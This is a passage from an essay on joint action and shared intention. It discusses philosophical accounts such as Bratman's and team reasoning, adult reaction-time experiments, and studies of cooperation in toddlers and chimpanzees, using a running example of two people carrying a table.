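A less promising reply is that their intentions don't depend on each other in the right way, because Ayesha would stop caring what Beatrice intends if the gun slid back within reach. But Bratman allows people's intentions to depend on each other for practical reasons, such as needing help with luggage, and being unable to steer alone is such a reason. The case is therefore better evidence that there is more than one kind of partnership than that Bratman has failed to describe any kind.

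### Reasoning as a team

Pacherie (2011), in *Framing Joint Action*, objects that Bratman's account demands too much of people's ability to think about each other's minds. She looks for a simpler kind of shared intention in team reasoning, which economists developed to solve puzzles such as Hi-Lo. In this game, two players each choose *a* or *b* without communicating. If both choose *a*, each gets 2. If both choose *b*, each gets 1. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

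Suppose the players are Ann and Ben, who are carrying the table from opposite ends and can't hear each other. They can tip it on its side to fit through the nearby doorway (*a*) or keep it upright and take the longer way through the garden (*b*). In each cell, the first number is Ann's payoff and the second is Ben's.

| | Ben tips the table | Ben keeps it upright |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann tips the table** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
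| **Ann keeps it upright** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Obviously both should tip the table. But in standard game theory, Ann can only choose what is best given what she expects of Ben. If she thinks he will tip it with probability *p*, she can expect 2*p* from tipping and 1 − *p* from keeping it upright, so she should tip if *p* is more than one third. To know *p*, she has to know what Ben expects of her, and he is in the same position. Both tipping and both keeping it upright are Nash equilibria, in which neither player can gain by changing alone, and the theory gives no reason to prefer the better one.

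In team reasoning, a person asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" According to the economist Michael Bacharach, someone who reasons this way works out the best combination of actions for the whole team and then does her part in it. Ann compares all four cells, sees that 2, 2 is best for both of them, and tips her end. Ben does the same, and neither needs to predict what the other will do.

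Pacherie (2013), in *Intentional joint agency*, uses this idea to define what she calls "shared intention lite". Two people share an intention to do something if:

- each thinks of himself or herself as a member of a team made up of the two of them,
- each believes that the other does so too,
- each reasons that this is the best choice for the team, and
- each therefore intends to do his or her part.

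Neither person needs an intention about the other's intentions. Pacherie's 2011 version of the account also left out the belief that the other person identifies with the team. Adding this belief makes the account more plausible, since otherwise two people could share an intention while each thought the other was acting alone. But it also requires some of the thinking about other minds that Pacherie wanted to avoid.

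Gold and Sugden (2006) argue in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency* that the core of standard accounts of collective intentions counts all behaviour in a Nash equilibrium as collectively intended, although some equilibria involve no cooperation. They explain cooperation by the reasoning that led to people's intentions. Bratman replies, in a passage quoted in *From Team Reasoning to Shared Intention*, that we need to know what shared intentions do before we can say which kinds of reasoning properly lead to them. On his view, if Ann and Ben mesh their plans and help each other, it matters less how they came to intend the move.

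Team reasoning also depends on both people seeing themselves as a team. Bacharach thought this happens more or less automatically when they notice that they have common interests and need each other, as in Hi-Lo. It is less certain in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Pacherie reports that 40 to 50% of people cooperate when they play it once, anonymously and for money. The cooperators may be thinking as a team, while the others mainly notice that a partner could take advantage of them.

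Even people who think as a team may not know which part to take. Pacherie gives the example of Searle's two cooks, who could both conclude that they should make the sauce and still not know who should stir and who should pour. The choice of who goes through the door backwards has the same structure:

| | Ben goes forwards | Ben goes backwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann goes forwards** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
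| **Ann goes backwards** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

Two combinations are tied as best for the team, so neither team reasoning nor parallel planning settles which one to choose. In this game, unlike Hi-Lo, the partners also need to do different things, so both methods are least helpful where partners have to divide complementary roles. They need something else to break the tie, such as a habit, a gesture or an earlier agreement.

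### Acting together without a shared intention

Some philosophers doubt that people need a shared intention of any kind to act together. Asarnow, in *Shared Agency without Shared Intention*, imagines a series of creatures that can't make plans for the future and asks how much they could do together. The simplest have beliefs and also desires about what happens to themselves. A more sophisticated pair walking down Fifth Avenue also have desires about each other's actions and desires. Their attitudes to the walk mirror Bratman's five conditions, with desires in place of intentions.

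When such creatures act on these desires, they will wait for and help each other much as human companions do. Asarnow's best argument is a comparison with Bratman's example of people who meet by accident and walk together briefly, perhaps with no wish to plan anything further. If those people are acting together, it is hard to see why the creatures aren't when they walk together.

One could object that the creatures' cooperation is precarious, because they may stop wanting to walk at any moment and it wouldn't be irrational of them to stop. Asarnow replies that human planners often fail to follow through too, and then adds a more stable creature that has "volitions", which are decisions to act now or very soon. But if two of these creatures each decide that both will walk, by way of both their decisions, they seem to have something very like a short-lived shared intention. Asarnow leaves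 open whether volitions are a type of intention. The argument is therefore a stronger case against the need for planning ahead than against the need for shared intention.

It therefore directly challenges Kaufmann's claim that structured cooperation requires distal intentions. She could reply that the creatures are imaginary and that a walk has little structure. Asarnow concedes that the creatures couldn't plan a party together, let alone run a company.

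Salomone-Sehr goes further and argues that performers don't even need to want to act together. In one example, each dancer in a ballet company is a narcissist who would love to have the stage to himself. An authoritarian choreographer designs the whole performance and gives each dancer a part. Each dancer intends only to follow his own steps, and would do so even if the others failed to turn up. Nobody in the company intends the performance as a whole, but they still dance it together.

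Salomone-Sehr concludes that people act together if and only if their activities conform to a common plan and that plan helps to explain why they all conform. The plan can be in a choreographer's head or on the floor of a subway station, where footprint stickers guide passengers along paths that prevent collisions. It may not even need a planner, if a pattern of activity persists through a process like natural selection. But if two people each follow their own plan for both of them to jump, and they happen to jump at the same moment, they are not acting together.

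The dancer example is a problem for the view that acting together always requires a shared intention. It doesn't refute Bratman, who offers only sufficient conditions and sets aside groups in which someone has authority. A defender of the stronger view could say that passengers on footprint stickers aren't doing anything together, and Salomone-Sehr grants that some of this disagreement is about words. A better reply is that the choreographer's plan can explain why the steps fit together, but not why people would try to repair a performance that was going wrong. If a dancer misses his entrance, the others have no reason to cover for him unless it helps their own performance. Partners who intended the whole ballet would have such a reason.

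The choreographer's distal intention gives the dancers their different parts. The ballet therefore supports a weaker version of Kaufmann's claim, in which someone's distal intention structures the activity but the participants don't have to share it. Cases without any planner would count against even this version.

### What an early decision adds

At the doorway, Ann and Ben are in the same room and can see the table. Suppose instead that they decide on Monday to take it to Ann's sister's flat on Saturday. Until then, they can't tell what to do next by looking at what is in front of them. But because they have decided on the move, Ben borrows a van on Wednesday and Ann turns down an invitation to lunch.

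They can also settle in advance who will do what. They can decide on the day who goes through the door backwards, but deciding earlier matters when the roles need different preparation. If the table's legs have to come off first, one of them should bring a spanner and the other the van. Unless they agree on this beforehand, they may both arrive with spanners and no van.

Ann and Ben may also disagree about who should do what. Ben has a bad back and doesn't want the lower end of the table on the stairs. Ann offers to take it if he cooks on Sunday. They can bargain because both treat moving the table as settled, and because Ben can commit on Monday to cooking on Sunday. Asarnow's creatures could bargain about the walk they are on, but not about Sunday's dinner. Team reasoning can't replace the bargaining either, because it starts from a ranking of what is best for the team, and Ann and Ben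 still have to agree on how much Ben's back should count.

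## Pairs of adults in the laboratory: when partners plan for each other's part

When Ann and Ben carry a table through a door, Ann may know only their shared goal and her own job, which is to lift the near end. Or she may also know how the two jobs are related, for example that she has to tip her end whichever way Ben tips his. The 2017 review *Joint Action*, by Cordula Vesper and colleagues, describes a minimal account on which partners need to represent only their goal and the fact that they will reach it with someone else. Parallel planning requires more, because each person has to plan for both ends of the table.

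Psychologists usually study this by measuring people's response times and errors. In a typical task, each person presses one of two keys, and the partner's action sometimes matches the participant's and sometimes differs. People tend to start an action sooner when they have just watched someone do the same thing, which suggests that seeing an action makes them ready to imitate it. This readiness interferes when partners have complementary roles. Marschner, Knoblich and Dignath (2026), in *Do Individual and Joint Action Goals Modulate Imitative Response Tendencies?*, give the example of handing someone a glass of champagne, when the two people have to grip the glass differently. If a common goal reduces the delay or errors that come with doing something different from a partner, people may be treating the two actions as parts of one plan.

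### Playing melodies and clinking glasses

Early results suggested that partners plan for each other's part. According to *Joint Action*, people find an action easier when their goal is to complement someone than when the setting calls for imitation. Marschner and colleagues cite a range of studies in which asking people to complement a partner reduced or even reversed the advantage of imitating. But people given this instruction may simply be following a rule to do the opposite, which they could do without any common goal.

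A better test compares people who act together with people who act side by side. In a 2018 experiment by Sacheli and colleagues, participants took turns playing notes with a virtual partner, sometimes with the same movement as the partner and sometimes with a different one. Making a different movement usually impairs performance, but Friebe, Sebanz and Knoblich (2026) report in *Representing relations between individual contributions* that this impairment disappeared when participants had the goal of creating a melody together. In *Joint action goals reduce visuomotor interference effects from a partner’s incongruent actions*, Clarke, McEllin and colleagues also found a smaller impairment when people had a joint goal.

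In *Attention Allocation and Task Representation during Joint Action Planning*, Kourtis, Knoblich and colleagues (2014) studied brain activity before partners move. They recorded it in 16 people, each sitting across a table from a partner who worked with the researchers. A symbol showed the participant which of three actions to prepare: lifting a glass and clinking it with the partner's, making the same movement alone, or lifting two glasses and clinking them together. After a 1.5-second delay, another signal cued them to move.

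A slow electrical signal that builds up while people prepare to act was larger before a joint clink than before the same movement alone, and not significantly smaller than before a two-handed clink. Participants also seemed to divide their attention between the two glasses, as they did before lifting both themselves. But a signal linked to preparing one particular hand was no larger before a joint clink than before the solo movement. Participants apparently prepared for the partner's action without simulating the partner's hand movement. Kourtis and colleagues suggest that the details of that movement mattered little because the glasses always met in the same place.

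The partner did nothing on the solo trials, so the difference may come from expecting another person to move at the same moment, whether or not the two are cooperating. Kourtis and colleagues acknowledge that they had no condition in which two people planned separate actions. Formica and Brass (2024) included such a condition in *Coordinated social interactions are supported by integrated neural representations*. In their study, 36 people drew shapes at the same time as a virtual partner, either in synchrony as a joint action or merely alongside. Formica and Brass conclude that the brain combines both people's parts when the two coordinate.

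### Working out one's own part from the partner's

Friebe and colleagues asked whether partners always plan at the joint level or only when it helps them with their own part. In their first experiment, 24 people worked in pairs to copy a black-and-white pattern made of two blocks, one above the other. Each person controlled one block and pressed a key to turn it left or right. Before the pattern appeared, each person saw two cues, for one second each:

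- The joint cue showed how the two parts were related. An equals sign meant that both people would have to turn their blocks the same way, and a crossed-out equals sign meant that they would have to turn them in different ways. On half the trials, a circle gave no information.
- The individual cue showed the person's own part, the partner's part or, on a third of the trials, nothing useful.

The cue about the relation between the two parts is most informative when a participant also knows the partner's part. If Ann knows that Ben will turn his block left and that their parts differ, she can work out that she has to turn hers right.

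The researchers combined speed and accuracy into one score, where lower is better, by dividing the average reaction time by the proportion of correct responses. Someone who averaged 450 milliseconds and got 90% of responses right would score 500.

| What the individual cue showed | Score with the relation known in advance | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own part | about 367 | about 367 |
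| The partner's part | 486 | 596 |
| Nothing useful | 611 | 640 |

Knowing the relation improved the score by 110 milliseconds when people also knew the partner's part, but made no detectable difference when they knew their own part. Friebe and colleagues conclude that partners switch flexibly between joint and individual planning and use the relation when it helps them prepare their own action.

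People didn't use the relation perfectly, though. Those who knew both the relation and their partner's part had all the information they needed to prepare, and about a second to work out their own part, but they still scored 119 milliseconds worse than people who had seen their own part directly. Some may have skipped the inference on some trials and waited for the pattern.

The small benefit of 29 milliseconds in the last row is harder to explain. Ann can't know from an equals sign alone which way to turn her block, since both people might turn left or both might turn right. Friebe and colleagues suggest that the sign helps at the level of the pair, by reducing four possible combinations to two. They also consider a less social explanation, in which people treat the crossed-out equals sign as an instruction to reverse whatever the next cue shows, without thinking about a partner. As they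 point out, this can't explain the last row, where there is nothing to reverse. But halving the number of possible patterns could also make the pattern easier to recognise for someone working alone. The experiment can't rule this out, because every participant had a partner.

People did better overall when both had to turn their blocks the same way (499) than when they had to turn them differently (523). Knowing the relation helped about equally in both cases. The partners therefore used a general way of relating two parts, which worked for both matching and different contributions.

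Friebe and colleagues ran two more experiments, each with 24 new people. In one, they told participants that in half the blocks of trials the individual cues would be right only 75% of the time. When the cues were always right, knowing the relation again helped most when people also knew the partner's part (552 compared with 603). When the cues were unreliable, knowing the relation still helped slightly (562 compared with 580), but no longer especially when people knew the partner's part. It makes sense to put less effort into working out your own part from your partner's if you may be wrong about what your partner will do. In the other experiment, the researchers varied the order of the cues. The benefit was about the same whether people learned the relation before or after the partner's part, so they don't seem to need a joint plan before they can fit a partner's action into it.

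The experiments are small. Friebe and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 52 people to detect medium-sized interactions reliably, so if people who already knew their own part benefited modestly from also knowing the relation, the experiments could have missed it.

### Completing a sequence with a virtual partner

Marschner and colleagues tested whether a joint goal weakens the tendency to imitate. In their first online experiment, with 192 people, a virtual partner chose the higher or the lower of two playing cards. The participant then chose between the cards just above and just below the partner's, such as a seven or a nine if the partner took an eight.

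Some participants had an individual goal. Half of these always had to match the partner, taking their higher card when the partner had taken the higher one, and half always had to do the opposite. Other participants had a joint goal of building a rising or falling sequence with the partner. For example, some had to complete a rising sequence whenever the partner took the higher card, so they had to answer an eight with a nine, just as the matching participants did. The correct cards were the same under both kinds of goal, and only the description of the task differed.

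People who had to make the same kind of choice as the partner took 1,008 milliseconds on average, while those who had to make the opposite choice took 1,156. The researchers expected the joint goal to reduce this difference but found no evidence that it did. The data were about four times more likely under a statistical model in which the joint goal did not affect the difference than under one in which it did.

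The researchers thought the number sequences might have been too difficult, so they repeated the experiment with 188 new people, using lines of different heights instead of cards. Responses became faster, but opposite choices still took longer (942 milliseconds compared with 803). The gap was 181 milliseconds for people with a joint goal and 96 for people with an individual goal. The researchers had predicted the reverse, though the two gaps did not differ significantly.

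The side of the screen also affected response times. When people had to make the same kind of choice as their partner, they were faster if their card or line was on the same side as the partner's, by 19 milliseconds in the first experiment and 53 in the second. When they had to make the opposite choice, they were slower if the sides matched, though this was clear only in the second experiment. Marschner and colleagues suggest that people turn their instructions into a rule such as "do the opposite" and then inadvertently apply it to left and right as well. People make similar mistakes in tasks they do alone, so the effect of side may have little to do with cooperation.

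Such a rule could also explain why the joint goal made no difference. Participants may have replaced the joint goal, "complete a rising sequence when your partner takes the higher card", with the equivalent but simpler rule "take the higher card when your partner does". In the second experiment, those with a joint goal made more errors (4.7% compared with 3.4%), which fits the idea that they found their instructions harder. If participants did replace the goal, the experiments show that it takes more than an instruction to give people a joint goal, and provide less evidence about what happens when people really have one. Participants also had little reason to feel part of a team, since they always had to adapt to their partner, a computer program that never adapted to them.

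### Do partners represent the relation only when it helps?

Marschner and colleagues tentatively conclude from their results that partners may normally represent their own and the other person's actions separately, and work out how the actions complement each other only when this helps with the task. This would save effort, since two people who each know their part can often just do it. Ann, for example, can paint the upper walls without thinking about how Ben is scraping the lower ones.

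The block experiments seem to support this, since the relation made no difference to people who already knew their own part. But Kourtis, Woźniak and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence for we-representations during joint action planning*, found the opposite with pairs who had to act in synchrony to form a particular arrangement of their hands. People started sooner when they knew the arrangement in advance, whether or not they also knew their own part.

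The two results are compatible if knowing the relation is more useful when partners have to move together. In the block task, each person could respond without waiting for the other, so Friebe and colleagues warn against applying their findings to tightly synchronised actions. However, we can explain almost any result by saying that the relation was useful in one task but not in another. To test this explanation, researchers would have to predict which tasks make the relation useful before measuring how people respond.

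A more basic limitation is that reaction times cannot reveal whether someone represents the relation unless doing so changes how quickly or accurately they respond. Someone who knows that she has to turn her block right may also have in mind that her partner will turn his left, without responding any faster. So the results with the blocks could mean either that partners represent the relation only when it helps, or that they always represent it but it affects their speed only when it helps.

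In *What's Yours Is Mine*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had pairs of strangers search the same display of pictures for different things, such as animals for one person and plants for the other. A trial counted as a success only if both answered correctly. Neither person needed to pay attention to the partner's pictures, but in a surprise memory test people recognised them better than pictures that neither partner had been looking for. In another experiment, people still recognised them better three days later, and the pairs searched more efficiently after swapping targets. Li and colleagues think people keep track of a partner's goals partly because they may later have to take over the partner's role.

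This is evidence that people take in more about a partner's part than they need at the time, but it isn't clear that cooperation is the reason. In earlier experiments described by Li and colleagues, pairs who sat side by side but searched separately also remembered more of each other's pictures than of other pictures. Remembering what a partner was looking for is also different from representing how the two searches fit together.

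These experiments are better evidence about proximal coordination than about distal intentions. In most of them, partners had no more than a few seconds to prepare, and the researchers had already decided who would do what. Ann and Ben decided to move the table five days before they moved it, and they had to settle for themselves who would bring the van.

### Giving groups a plan in advance

Some researchers have given groups an if-then plan before they start, of the kind that helps individuals reach their goals, but phrased in terms of "we" instead of "I". In *Planning and Performance in Small Groups* (Thürmer, Wieber and Gollwitzer, 2017), groups of three students stood in a triangle and held up a heavy ball together, each with one arm outstretched, for as long as they could. After a first round, some groups planned that if their muscles hurt, they would ignore the pain and tell themselves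 "We can do it!" Others made the same plan about "my" muscles and "I". Two sets of comparison groups adopted the same strategy without the if-then wording. All groups then held the ball again.

| Wording of the goal and plan | First round (seconds) | Second round (seconds) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I", without if-then | 191 | 142 | −49 |
| "I", with if-then | 213 | 182 | −31 |
| "We", without if-then | 194 | 176 | −18 |
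| "We", with if-then | 140 | 160 | +20 |

In the 47 groups analyzed, both the if-then wording and the word "we" improved the change from the first round to the second. Groups with a "we" if-then plan also talked to each other about as much in the second round as in the first, whereas those with an "I" if-then plan spoke about 100 fewer words.

The improvement is less impressive because the groups with a "we" if-then plan had given up earliest in the first round, before they made the plan. They may therefore have been less tired and had more room to improve. In the second round, they still held the ball for less time than the groups with an "I" if-then plan. Thürmer and colleagues think the groups differed in physical ability at the start, and report that taking height into account didn't change the result.

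In a second experiment, with 38 groups, the researchers tested whether "we" plans work because they get people to talk. They encouraged some groups to talk and told others to stay silent, look away from each other and wear headsets. Groups with a "we" plan tended to do better when they could talk, while groups with an "I" plan tended to do better when they couldn't. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but neither comparison was significant on its own.

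The groups formed their intentions a few minutes before the second round, so these are small-scale distal intentions. But everyone in a group had the same role, so any benefit of the plan came from helping people with matching roles to persist, not from dividing the work.

Plans can also affect whether people put their group first. In *Strategic Self-Regulation in Groups*, Thürmer, Wieber and Gollwitzer (2020) had 134 students play as airlines in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma for real money. Each student played eight rounds with members of the same alliance of airlines and eight with outsiders. Students who had planned that "we" would make sure the alliance got the highest payoff cooperated with fellow members in an average of 4.8 of the eight rounds. Those who had planned to get the highest payoff for their own airline cooperated in 2.5, and those with a neutral plan in 2.3. The plans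 did not significantly affect how students treated outsiders, or how much they invested in a later game that the plans didn't mention.

Giving students only the goal of maximising the alliance's revenue had no detectable effect, which suggests that the plan added something to the goal. But the "we" and "I" plans differed in their aims as well as their pronouns, and Thürmer and colleagues note that an "I" plan aimed at the group's payoff still needs to be tested. Each student also made decisions alone, about anonymous partners and without learning what those partners had chosen. A plan with "we" in it can therefore belong to one person, like one of Searle's we-intentions, and needn't interlock with anyone else's plan.

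Thürmer and colleagues also describe an earlier study that comes closer to complementary roles. Each group member had different information, and the group could find the best option only by combining it. Groups that had made a "we" plan to review their information made better-informed decisions. The plan helped members use their different information, but the researchers had assigned it. A study of whether distal intentions lead people to take different roles would have to leave the roles open. Researchers could ask some pairs to settle on a joint task several days ahead, tell others about it only on the day, and compare how the pairs divide the work.

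## Children's joint tasks with different and with matching roles

Adults have had years of practice at dividing work, so experiments with them can't easily show which abilities it requires. Small children acquire these abilities one at a time. If they took on complementary roles at two but could not plan ahead for a partner until four, such roles could hardly depend on planning ahead.

In 2006, Warneken and colleagues gave 32 children, half of them 18 months old and half 24 months, four tasks that need two people. Two were problems with a toy to get out, and two were games with no prize:

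- Elevator (problem, different roles): one person pushes a cylinder up from below and holds it there, while the other reaches in from the opposite side and takes out a toy.
- Tube with handles (problem, matching roles): two people pull at opposite ends of a long tube to open it.
- Double tube (game, different roles): one person sends a wooden block down either of two sloping tubes, and the other catches it at the bottom in a tin can, which rattles.
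- Trampoline (game, matching roles): two people hold opposite sides of a cloth-covered ring and make a block bounce on it. The ring collapses if only one person holds it.

Two experimenters demonstrated each task, then one invited the child to join in. The children came twice within a week, and on the second visit they swapped roles in the elevator and double-tube tasks. The table shows how many of the 16 children in each age group succeeded at least once.

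| Task | The child's part | 18 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator | Taking out the toy | 16 | 16 |
| Elevator | Pushing up the cylinder | 12 | 15 |
| Double tube | Sending the block | 8 | 14 |
| Double tube | Catching the block | 3 | 8 |
| Tube with handles | Pulling a handle | 9 | 12 |
| Trampoline | Shaking the ring | 13 | 11 |

Different roles don't seem to have been harder for the children than matching ones. More children managed each role in the elevator task than managed to pull the tube open. But the tasks differed in other ways too, and the elevator interested the children most. The low numbers for catching also have little to do with coordination. Of the 21 children who didn't start catching, 11 wanted to throw the block instead and 10 weren't interested. Those who did take the role almost always held the can under the right tube.

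Sending the block is a better test of whether children fit their part to their partner's, because the sender has to choose the tube where the partner is holding the can. The 24-month-olds usually did, but the 18-month-olds chose the right tube no more often than chance. Five of the 14 younger children who played this part used the same tube every time, even after the adult moved to the other one. Their role was different from the adult's and could succeed only if he did his part, but they weren't adjusting to him.

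### When the partner stops

On the third and fourth tries at each task, the adult stopped for 15 seconds partway through and looked at the child without responding. A child who wanted only the toy might try to get it alone, while a child who saw the task as something they were doing together might try to get the adult to rejoin.

The children mainly responded by trying to re-engage the adult in 22% of interruptions at 18 months and 38% at 24 months, a difference that wasn't quite significant. In the rest, they mainly waited in position, tried to do the task alone or lost interest. But they communicated with him at some point in about 60% of interruptions, and every child did so at least once. Some pointed at the opening of the elevator while looking at him, and some of the older ones told him to "lift it". They tried to bring him back when the roles matched as well as when they differed,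 for example by pushing his end of the tube towards him or moving the trampoline closer to him.

Warneken and colleagues repeated the tasks with three young human-raised chimpanzees. Their partner was a familiar caretaker, the reward was food, and a door that the chimpanzees could lift replaced the elevator. All three took the food when the caretaker lifted the door, and two lifted it for her, though they sometimes seemed to do this for fun, and she had to time her reach to suit them. Two also pulled the tube open with her. None would play on the trampoline, and the two that caught the falling object in the double-tube game used their hands, never the can.

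The researchers interrupted the chimpanzees 22 times. The animals mainly tried to get the food alone in 11 cases, lost interest in 8 and waited in 3. They never visibly tried to re-engage the caretaker, although in other studies the same chimpanzees had handed people containers they couldn't open.

Three animals are too few to show what chimpanzees in general can do, and the researchers couldn't measure where the animals were looking. Other apes have tried to bring a partner back. According to *When and how do non-human great apes communicate to support cooperation?*, when partners refused to help pull a heavy box in a classic experiment by Meredith Crawford, two chimpanzees reached out and grabbed them by the shoulder or elbow. Both had taken part in hundreds of trials. *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* (Tomasello, 2022) also describes bonobos that prodded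 people to go on with a game. In one of these studies, though, the bonobos didn't try this with each other, and each preferred to play with an object alone.

### A partner or a useful tool

A child who pushes the handle towards the adult may simply have noticed that the tube won't open without the adult's help. The child would then be using the adult as what psychologists call a "social tool", and needn't have the goal that they do something together. Warneken and colleagues couldn't fully rule this out. They pointed out that 30 of the 32 children put a toy back into the apparatus at least once after getting it out, as if they wanted to continue the activity. But small children also like putting things into containers on their own.

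*Collaborative partner or social tool?* (2012) describes two experiments designed to separate these explanations. Children aged 21 and 27 months played games with an adult whose help was physically necessary in only some of them. Tomasello reports that children tried to re-engage the adult even when they could have played in much the same way alone. They therefore wanted more from the adult than physical help.

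Toddlers who call an adult back to a game may just find it more fun to play with the adult. Tomasello makes the same objection to studies of bonobos that went back to grooming the same partner after an interruption. He argues that the bonobos may just have preferred company, and that partners show commitment when they give something up to keep the activity going. By that standard, the toddlers haven't shown that they are committed to the game either.

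Researchers have tested for commitment by giving one partner the reward early. In an experiment by Greenberg and colleagues, two chimpanzees worked together for food, and one unexpectedly got its share halfway through. In almost every case, that chimpanzee took the food and left. In a version for children, the child who got her reward early put off enjoying it and kept working until her partner had one too. She had nothing more to gain for herself, so she no longer needed her partner as a social tool. But she may have kept working out of kindness, as she might help a child she hadn't been working with.

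An agreement at the start also seems to matter by the age of three. In *Three-Year-Olds’ Understanding of the Consequences of Joint Commitments*, children were walking with a puppet to fetch some containers when the puppet had to stop. Of the children who had agreed to play with the puppet, 67% waited or helped, compared with 20% of those who were playing individually. Tomasello adds that children protest when a partner breaks such an agreement, but not if the partner makes an excuse first. These children act much as Gilbert would expect of people with a joint commitment. But the comparison with toddlers suggests that children do things with a partner before they treat the partnership as binding.

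### One goal and two roles

The psychologist Michael Tomasello worked on most of these studies, which are the main evidence for his account of cooperation. In 2005, Tomasello and colleagues proposed that human thinking is set apart by "shared intentionality", the ability and motivation to take part in activities with shared goals and intentions. In the current version of the account, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains it, partners have a joint goal when each has the goal that they act together and both know that they share it. Each partner also has an individual role and must coordinate it with the other's.

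The account combines a joint goal with individual roles. It takes Bratman's idea that each person's goal includes the other, and Gilbert's idea that partners who have made a commitment may rebuke each other. However, the roles can match, as when a child and an adult each pull one handle of the tube, so a joint goal doesn't by itself produce complementary roles. The partners also don't have to form the goal well in advance, since a child can accept an invitation to play and start at once.

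Researchers disagree about whether only humans cooperate in this way. Some argue that chimpanzees and orangutans may also form joint goals and make commitments. The disagreement is partly about what counts as enough evidence, as with the bonobos that resumed their grooming.

### Playing the other part

If partners have both roles in mind, playing one should teach them something about the other, and this is easiest to see when they swap roles. Carpenter, Tomasello and Striano (2005), in *Role reversal imitation and language in typically developing infants*, looked for simple swaps in infants of 12 and 18 months. Many at both ages would do to an adult what the adult had just done to them. The younger infants found it harder to swap roles when an object was involved, as when an adult holds out a box for a child to drop a toy into and the child then holds out the box for the adult.

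Carpenter and colleagues found little sign of role swapping in children with autism. Among these children and the 18-month-olds, those who swapped roles more also tended to have better language, which similarly involves switching between speaker and listener. But an infant who copies an adult's action may not understand how the two roles fit together. In an earlier study by Hildy Ross and Susan Lollis, infants sometimes took the adult's turn in a game when the adult stopped playing. They may have understood her role, or they may have been imitating her or trying to play alone.

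Fletcher, Warneken and Tomasello (2012), in *Differences in cognitive processes underlying the collaborative activities of children and chimpanzees*, asked whether experience of one role makes the other easier to learn. They gave pairs of chimpanzees and pairs of three- and five-year-olds two tasks with complementary roles. Some individuals were new to the task, while others had already played the opposite role with a different partner. Pairs of both species could solve the tasks, which was the first experimental demonstration that chimpanzees can coordinate complementary roles. Children did better in a role if they had played the other one before, but the chimpanzees showed no reliable benefit.

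Fletcher and colleagues conclude that children, unlike chimpanzees, combine both roles in a single "birds-eye-view" of the task. This view resembles Butterfill's parallel planning, so the result supports his account of how roles fit together more than it supports Bratman's.

The negative result for chimpanzees is weaker than the positive one for children. In *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) mentally represent collaboration?* (Warren, McEwen and Call, 2025), the chimpanzees that had played the other role learned about 50% faster, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Tomasello also thinks the actions may have been too complicated to learn from the other side of the apparatus.

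Warren and colleagues tried a simpler task with ten chimpanzees at Edinburgh Zoo. A grape lay at one end of a small see-saw. When the see-saw tipped, the grape rolled onto a strip of paper, which the chimpanzee could pull to get the grape. For five of the animals, a person tipped the see-saw by hand. For the other five, a falling lever tipped it while the person looked away. After 100 trials, the person and the lever stopped tipping the see-saw, and the chimpanzees had 12 chances to tip it themselves.

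Three chimpanzees in each group succeeded at least once, so having had a partner didn't help overall. Two of those that had worked with a person tipped the see-saw by hand, as the person had, six times each. None of the chimpanzees in the lever group did this. The successful ones in that group used a stick or levered the see-saw over with the paper, as did the third successful chimpanzee in the partnered group.

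The difference in method was statistically significant, but the same two chimpanzees did all the tipping by hand. Warren and colleagues warn that these two may have been more dexterous or more motivated. Seeing a hand touch the see-saw may also have drawn their attention to the right spot without making them think of tipping as a partner's job. The experiment does not settle whether some chimpanzees learn a partner's role by working alongside that partner.

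The chimpanzees also made about two gestures or calls per trial towards the motionless experimenter, such as tapping the table or pushing their fingers through the mesh. This contrasts sharply with the behaviour of the three young chimpanzees in the 2006 study. But chimpanzees that had never had her as a partner gestured or called about as often, with no significant difference. The chimpanzees also communicated more after pulling out the paper too early, when tipping the see-saw could no longer get them the grape. They may therefore have been asking for food rather than asking a partner to resume her role.

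### Choosing a tool before the task begins

In all these experiments, the partners were already at the apparatus and could see what to do next. In *Young children's planning in a collaborative problem-solving task*, Warneken, Steinwender and colleagues (2014) required partners to divide the labour earlier. Pairs of three-year-olds and pairs of five-year-olds had to choose tools before they started work on an apparatus that needed two different ones. If both children chose the same tool, they couldn't do the job.

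Sometimes each child had both kinds of tool to choose from. At other times, one child had to choose first while the other had only one tool available. The child with the choice had to anticipate which part the partner would be able to play and take the tool for the other part.

Five-year-olds chose well in both situations, but three-year-olds didn't do so consistently. The three-year-olds did better than chance if they started with the version in which the partner had only one tool, perhaps because it drew their attention to what the partner could do. Talking during the choice also made three-year-olds more successful, but not five-year-olds. When both children have both tools, they face the same kind of tie as Ann and Ben at the door. They can break it by talking, or one child can wait to see what the other picks up.

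A correct choice shows that a child can settle on a part in a joint task before the task starts, and can choose that part because of what the partner will do. Of all the experiments, this one comes closest to showing a distal intention that produces a complementary role. But the children used the tools soon after choosing them, a much shorter delay than in Bratman's trip to Boston. A child could also choose correctly by following a simple rule, such as taking whichever tool the partner doesn't have, without thinking about the partner's plans. Even then, she would be choosing a tool for something the two of them would do later.

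Other studies find that planning for a partner improves at about this age. Rakoczy and colleagues (2014) found that three-year-olds could work out who needed to do what in the present, but only four-year-olds could also plan roles for later. Part of the difficulty is planning itself, since children also get better at planning their own problem-solving between three and five. But a partner seems to make planning harder. Gerson, Hunnius and Bekkering found that three-year-olds planned ahead better in a game requiring a sequence of actions when they played alone than with a partner.

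Chimpanzees can also match tools to roles. Alicia Melis and Tomasello gave one chimpanzee in each pair both tools needed for a task, and most handed their partner the right one. In a later experiment, one chimpanzee could see which of two boxes held the tools, and its partner had to choose a box. The first chimpanzee often stood near the correct box but never clearly pointed it out. The partner chose at random at first, but over many trials it learned to go to the box where the other was standing.

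Chimpanzees seem to find it hard to agree on something beforehand. In one experiment, two chimpanzees were eating raisins when bananas appeared a few metres away. They needed each other to get the bananas, and going for them meant losing the raisins. Usually one set off and the other followed. When a barrier made it hard for them to see each other, they succeeded less often, but they still never called or gestured before leaving the raisins, whereas children in the same situation often did. Tomasello thinks group hunts in the wild may begin in the same way, with one animal taking the risk and others following.

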